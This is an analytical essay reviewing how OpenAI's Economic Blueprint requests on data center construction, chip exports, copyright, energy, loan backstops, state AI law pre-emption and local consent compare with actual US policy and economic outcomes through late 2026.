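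Total U.S. construction spending was $1.65 trillion in the first nine months of 2026, down 2.9% from a year earlier before adjusting for higher costs, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. Obando's *Data centers kept nonresidential construction spending positive in September* (2026) reports that spending on data centers rose 8.6% that month, while home building fell 5.5%. Obando's *Construction backlog growth streak snapped in October* (2026) quotes Basu on the worsening prospects of the 88% of contractors without data center work.

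OpenAI's forecast came true partly because it was so low. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group formed by Meta, predicted 4.7 million temporary construction jobs and 697,000 permanent ones, according to CBS News. Employment figures so far suggest nothing on that scale.

### Chips and servers

American production of AI hardware has grown, but from a low base. Carpinelli and colleagues note that Asian companies such as Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung run most of the factories that make AI chips, while some American plants have started production with subsidies from the CHIPS Act of 2022. TSMC's first plant in Arizona began volume production in late 2024, before OpenAI published the Blueprint. In March 2025, TSMC raised its planned investment in the state from $65 billion to $165 billion. Demand for AI chips was surely one reason, but the subsidies and the threat of tariffs make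 it hard to say how much of the expansion AI caused.

Most of the equipment still comes from abroad, as implied by Furman's figure of close to 90% for the import share of computers. Server imports, largely from Mexico and Vietnam, almost doubled in the first three quarters of 2025 compared with a year earlier. Mexico's exports of AI-related products now rival its exports of auto parts. American AI spending therefore paid for some industrial revival in Mexico.

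Tariff policy probably helped data centers but hurt domestic hardware manufacturing. Trump exempted AI equipment from his global tariffs in mid-2025, and the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, found that it was entering the country almost entirely free of them. The exemption kept data centers cheaper but removed a reason to build servers in the United States. A proclamation in January 2026 imposed a 25% tariff on some advanced chips and left open a wider second phase. *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), by the technology trade group CCIA, which opposes extending such tariffs to data centers, estimates that doing so would cost about $180 billion a year.

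### Manufacturing jobs

Official figures showed manufacturing employment recovering by late 2026. Manufacturers added 13,000 jobs in November, while the economy as a whole lost 6,000 (Smith, *November Jobs Report*, 2026). They had added 117,000 since a low in December 2025, or about 1% of a workforce of over 12 million, according to a Chinese news report on the official figures (每日经济新闻, *美国11月制造业就业人数增加1.3万人 半导体行业增加3000人*, 2026). Because that low came eleven months after the Blueprint was published, some of the gain only made up for earlier losses.

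AI probably accounts for part of the recovery. Makers of semiconductors and other electronic components added 3,000 of the November jobs, and makers of machinery and primary metals added 2,000 each. Data centers and power plants use these products, but so do many other customers.

The recovery may also be weaker than it looks. Chinn (2026) points out in *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?* that the payroll company ADP's count of manufacturing jobs has been essentially flat. Even in the official series, he finds very little recovery among production and non-supervisory workers. They are the group closest to what most people mean by factory workers, and a general revival of manufacturing would have to raise their employment.

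### Why factory construction fell

Furman reports that spending on factory construction fell 22% in a year, after adjustment for construction costs, which suggests that companies do not expect a broad revival. It fell again in October 2026, while data center construction rose (Obando, 2026, *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing*). In *Infrastructure is Destiny*, OpenAI had pointed to new factories as already driving growth.

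The end of a subsidized boom explains a good part of the fall in factory construction. Construction soared after Congress subsidized chip plants and clean energy manufacturing in 2022, and it had stopped growing before Trump returned to office. Some decline was likely as those projects neared completion. A July 2025 tax law cut back the clean energy credits but raised the credit for chip plants from 25% to 35%, so lost subsidies are a weaker explanation for any decline in chip plant construction.

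Construction of offices and warehouses, which had no comparable subsidies, also fell by 13% each. That suggests a cause common to all kinds of building, such as interest rates or the cost of labor and materials. Associated General Contractors of America's *Construction Spending Climbs in August From July but Trails Year-ago Level* (2026) listed all of these as risks. Tariffs on steel and machinery make a new factory more expensive, although they also protect what it produces. The AI boom added to the pressure by competing for electricians and, in Furman's account, pushing up interest rates in an economy already at full employment. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

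If the 13% fall in offices and warehouses is a crude measure of these general pressures, about 9 points of the 22% would be due to causes specific to factories, mainly the end of the subsidized boom. That share could well be larger, because offices and warehouses had problems of their own, such as remote work and earlier overbuilding.

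## Chips, data and energy: the policies requested and the policies adopted

By December 2026 the federal government had granted some of the Blueprint's requests, ignored others, and moved in the opposite direction on two.

| Request | Outcome | Date and instrument |
|---|---|---|
| A Compact for AI with allies | Partly adopted | Pax Silica declaration, December 2025 |
| Easier exports to partner countries | Partly adopted | Executive order, July 2025; new license rule for five countries, November 2026 |
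| Limits on exporting frontier models to adversaries | Reversed | Commerce Department rule, January 2025, dropped in May 2025 |
| Freedom to train on public material | Partly adopted | Two trial court rulings, June 2025; no statute |
| Digitized government data | Partly adopted | Genesis Mission order, November 2025 |
| AI Economic Zones with fast permits | Partly adopted | Executive order, July 2025 |
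| Faster approval of solar and wind | Reversed | Interior Department reviews and tax law, July 2025 |
| Support for nuclear power | Adopted | Four executive orders, May 2025 |
| Far more federal spending on power lines | Not adopted | Separate loan decisions only |
| Federal backstops | Partly adopted | Loans and guarantees for power projects, none for data centers |
| Pre-emption of state safety laws | Not adopted | Senate vote, July 2025; executive order, December 2025 |

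The Blueprint did not necessarily cause the policies that match its requests. President Biden signed an order opening federal land to AI data centers the day after OpenAI published its paper, so officials must have written the order earlier. The Trump administration received more than 10,000 comments on its own AI plan, and many of OpenAI's competitors also wanted faster permits and more electricity.

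### Chips and allies

OpenAI wanted American companies to sell frontier models to friendly countries and keep them from hostile ones. It also proposed a Compact for AI, in which allies would share capital and supply chains and accept common security standards.

The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration announced the day OpenAI published the Blueprint, did some of this. The United States and 18 close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, about 120 countries faced caps, and China and other countries under arms embargoes could buy none. The rule also required licenses to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful closed models. But the caps applied to many countries that OpenAI saw as customers.

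Lehane (2025) therefore asked the White House in March to keep the three tiers and remove the caps. Under his proposal, any country that committed to "democratic AI" could join the top tier, and the middle tier would hold only countries with a record of letting controlled chips leak to China. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the whole rule, including the limits on model weights.

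The administration then promoted exports. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for selling allies the full range of American AI technology, and an executive order directed the Commerce Department to support export packages of chips, models and software. Pax Silica, which the State Department launched that December with Japan, South Korea, Britain and others, comes closest to the Compact, but it is a declaration about secure supply chains and creates no pool of capital for data centers.

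In November 2026, the US introduced something like OpenAI's middle tier. A new rule requires licenses for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the commerce secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rule is also meant to stop Chinese companies from training models on American chips in data centers abroad. It took effect on 19 November, according to *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026).

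### Selling chips to China

While courting allies, the administration loosened restrictions on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier controls, but it relented in July and then asked for 15% of the revenue. In December, Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200 in return for 25%. Under a January 2026 rule, officials review license applications for such sales case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them.

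By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had requested. These figures come from a congressional committee and were reported in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. The official in charge of export controls had pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

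An eight-chip H200 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the approved chips would need about 1.1 gigawatts. That is more than the computing equipment at Stargate's Abilene campus uses, although Abilene's newer chips do more computation per watt.

Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of chips in its latest quarter and then stopped shipping despite having approval. At a rough price of $25,000 each, that would be under 100,000 chips.

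Supporters of the sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and deprive Huawei, China's leading chip designer, of customers. That strategy makes sense if the contest is over who supplies the world's chips, but it fits badly with the Blueprint's view that computing power decides who leads in AI, because the H200s would give Chinese developers more computing power. The administration was less committed to that view than OpenAI was. In March 2025, Lehane had asked for strict chip controls on China to continue, and suggested extending them to chips for running models on a large scale.

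### Learning from public material

OpenAI's request to train on publicly available information raises the legal question of whether training is fair use, an exception in American copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. To decide, judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market.

By March, OpenAI was presenting this as a matter of national security. If Chinese developers could use all data and American ones could not, Lehane wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over".

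Two trial judges gave AI companies much of what they wanted in June 2025, but with conditions. In a case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, mainly because the writers suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. He wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases. Earlier that year, a third judge had rejected a fair use defense from Ross Intelligence, which had copied a rival's legal summaries to build its own search tool.

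Federal officials took different positions on AI training and copyright. The Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that some training would be fair use and some would not. Trump said in July that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article used to train their models, although his Action Plan did not address the question. In March 2026 the White House told Congress that it considered training lawful but wanted the courts to decide.

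The security argument requires evidence that copyright costs are large enough to affect which country leads in AI. Anthropic's settlement of about $1.5 billion would pay for about 37 megawatts of data center capacity at Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41 billion per gigawatt, a small amount for a company of its size. But the settlement covered only about 500,000 books, and licensing the whole web could cost far more or be impossible.

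OpenAI's request to digitize government records attracted less attention. In his Genesis Mission order, Trump directed the Energy Department to build a platform for training AI on federal scientific data. The platform serves the same purpose for science but is narrower than OpenAI's proposal, which covered paper records across the government.

### Zones, subsidies and gas

The Economic Blueprint proposed AI Economic Zones, in which local, state and federal governments would jointly speed up permits for data centers and their power plants. No program has that name, but the July 2025 order carried out much of the federal part by easing environmental review for data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand and by offering them federal land. OpenAI says its planned campus in Ohio lies partly on land that the Energy Department controls at a former uranium enrichment plant.

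The Blueprint named solar arrays, wind farms and nuclear reactors as the projects to speed up, but federal policy diverged sharply from it on solar and wind. The July 2025 tax law ended the main credits for solar and wind projects that neither start construction by July 2026 nor enter service by the end of 2027. The Interior Department also added reviews that slowed projects on federal land. Trump did support nuclear power, ordering faster licensing and setting a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050, though new large reactors will provide little electricity before the 2030s.

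Spending on power lines did not increase dramatically. The Energy Department guaranteed a $1.6 billion loan to rebuild lines in the Midwest and nearby states, but canceled a $4.9 billion guarantee for a line that would have carried mostly wind power from Kansas. In its October 2025 letter to the White House, OpenAI gave the example of a Midwestern line that took 13 years to complete.

Developers who cannot wait for a grid connection are building gas plants next to their data centers. Permits in Texas cover about 26 GW of such plants, half as much capacity as the whole country added in 2024. Many of these plants may never operate, since a permit costs much less than a turbine. On-site gas gets a campus running sooner, but it does little to modernize the grid unless the plant also connects to it.

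According to the same letter, China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51 GW. OpenAI called the difference an "electron gap" and asked for a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year. The gap widened in 2025, when China added over 500 GW and the United States about 53 GW.

These figures measure maximum output, and a solar farm averages only 15 to 25% of its maximum over a year. Solar and wind made up about 357 GW of China's 429 GW. Counting average output instead would shrink both countries' totals but would not close the gap, because most of the American additions were solar farms and batteries too. The United States was withdrawing support from solar and wind, which accounted for most of China's lead.

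Still, the electron gap is a poor measure of the AI race. China uses more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and most of its new power goes to factories, homes and vehicles. It has plenty of power for data centers but too few advanced chips, which makes the H200 sales more important. American developers can buy the chips but struggle to get power for them.

### The backstop dispute

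OpenAI asked for "offtake purchase commitments and credit enhancements" on its last page of requests. In an offtake agreement, the government promises to buy a project's output, such as electricity or computing time, so lenders know the project will have revenue. With a credit enhancement, such as a loan guarantee, the government agrees to cover some of the lenders' losses with taxpayers' money. On a $10 billion loan, a guarantee that cut the interest rate by one percentage point would save the borrower $100 million a year.

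The request caused little trouble until 5 November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the government could backstop the financing of AI chips. She withdrew the word within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the term had muddied her point. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI, and that if one company failed, others would take its place. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. He said it had discussed guarantees for chip factories, which he considered a different matter.

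OpenAI's own papers make that denial hard to accept in full. In a March paper, Lehane supported tax credits, loans, and "government offtake and guarantees" to bring capital into AI infrastructure. The paper also replaced the $175 billion in waiting funds with "hundreds of billions of dollars", again without a source, so OpenAI was asking for more public help while describing a larger pool of private money. In June, OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) proposed an American AI Leadership Reserve, which would sign long-term contracts for computing power.

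The October letter, sent nine days before Friar spoke, asked for loans and guarantees for manufacturers of grid equipment and other supplies, and for federal loans to speed up new power lines. It also asked the government to extend the tax credit for chip plants to AI data centers, which would need a vote in Congress. At the current rate of 35%, a credit on the full cost of a data center would be worth about $14 billion per gigawatt by Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate. Altman could truthfully say that the credit was not a guarantee, but it would have cost taxpayers money even if every project succeeded.

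### Pre-emption and the states

OpenAI had proposed that companies that volunteered for federal testing be exempt from state AI laws. In March, Lehane counted 781 AI bills in the states and suggested turning the federal AI Safety Institute into a single "front door" for companies. The Commerce Department took a similar step in June, when it renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main contact for testing, but companies did not get the exemption.

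The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December, supporters tried again and failed to attach pre-emption to the annual defense bill. Trump then signed an executive order in which he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and Lehane had noted in March that pre-emption would need an act of Congress.

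The states continued to legislate. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois added a requirement for annual independent audits from 2028.

OpenAI also changed its position. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) backed all three laws and called for mandatory federal rules to replace the voluntary scheme. He described a "reverse federalism" in which states adopt similar laws until Congress makes them national.

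Lehane attributed the change to a jump in what AI models could do. Political failure probably also contributed, because OpenAI could no longer expect Congress to override state laws, and three similar laws are much easier to comply with than fifty different ones. OpenAI's leaders were not united in supporting state regulation. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had helped fund a political group that campaigned against the New York law's sponsor.

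### Local consent

In January 2025, OpenAI treated local government mainly as a partner in issuing permits and hardly considered that residents might refuse data centers. A poll by the energy news site Heatmap that September found that only 44% of Americans would welcome a data center nearby. Much of the opposition concerned electricity bills, water and secrecy.

Electricity bills can rise because utilities usually spread the cost of new lines and plants over all their customers. If a utility spends $300 million to serve a data center campus that never opens, households may have to cover the cost. In January 2026, OpenAI promised that Stargate sites would "pay their own way" on energy, according to TheEnergyMag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026). Ruddarraju (2026), a technology executive at OpenAI, repeated the principle in an August letter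 to the governor of Texas.

The promise did not end opposition to data centers. On 3 November, voters in at least 38 localities approved limits or bans on them, according to RYT9's *OpenAI ประกาศยกระดับความโปร่งใสดาต้าเซ็นเตอร์ หวังลดแรงต้านประชาชน*, a Thai news report. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, reported that Democrats won both houses of Congress the same day after backing curbs on construction. The local votes are clear evidence of opposition, but the national result is weaker evidence because voters had many other reasons to choose a party.

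Two days later, OpenAI announced its National Community Compact. The company repeated the pledge on power costs and added financial assurances to protect other customers if a project is delayed or canceled. It also promised to reduce its data centers' power use when the grid is under strain, publish construction plans and noise projections in advance, and stop asking local officials for broad secrecy agreements. It proposed state laws that would limit such agreements and make developers pay for their electricity.

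OpenAI said it had planned the pledges before the vote, a claim Moon (2026) reported with some skepticism in *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*. VandeHei and Allen (2026) had described the plan in *Behind the Curtain* on 1 November, which supports OpenAI's account. Lehane told them his team had been preparing proposals since August. He also wanted people to call data centers "AI compute campuses".

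The new papers offer residents much more than the Blueprint did. In June 2025, OpenAI suggested trusts that would share a project's profits with its neighbors, modeled on Alaska's oil fund. The 2026 compact focuses on avoiding harm, which is less generous but easier for a town to check. The promise on secrecy has a wide exception for "competitively sensitive information". OpenAI also leases some of its campuses, so it will need the owners' cooperation.

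Critics had already doubted such promises. Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* welcomed the principle that data centers should pay their own way, but pointed out that Microsoft, OpenAI's longtime partner, had helped secure a European rule that keeps information about data centers' environmental impact from the public.

### The case for a race, and against it

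Lehane argued for treating AI as a race because China had said it aimed to lead the world by 2030 and could direct money, energy and talent toward that goal. He took DeepSeek's R1 model, released a week after the Blueprint, as evidence that the American lead was narrow. He also warned that Beijing could force a Chinese developer to hand over users' data or alter its models, a serious risk if other countries used those models to run power grids or hospitals. On this view, falling behind China would be dangerous even if Chinese models were cheap and good.

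That is a serious reason to care who supplies AI for sensitive uses, but it does not show that every part of the competition has only one winner. A hospital in Kenya can use an American model for one task and a Chinese one for another, and a medical discovery made in Shanghai can help patients in Ohio. The Blueprint also never defined winning, so the amount invested cannot be used to judge whether the race is over.

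Critics also fear that talk of a race makes AI less safe. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled the problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team chooses how careful to be, being careful slows it down, and the first team to finish determines whether the result is a disaster. Teams take less care when they have more to lose from a rival's victory, and knowing how far along their rivals are can increase the danger. The model leaves out governments, which could punish carelessness, but it explains why a company that stresses the harm of losing may also weaken the case for caution.

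By September 2026, OpenAI had partly accepted this concern. Lehane wrote that safety should set the pace of progress and called for compatible international standards on when development should slow or stop. He still wanted American leadership, but if China is close behind, an American slowdown would give Chinese developers time to catch up unless they slowed down too. In that case, OpenAI's proposal would need cooperation from China, which the Blueprint had treated only as an opponent.
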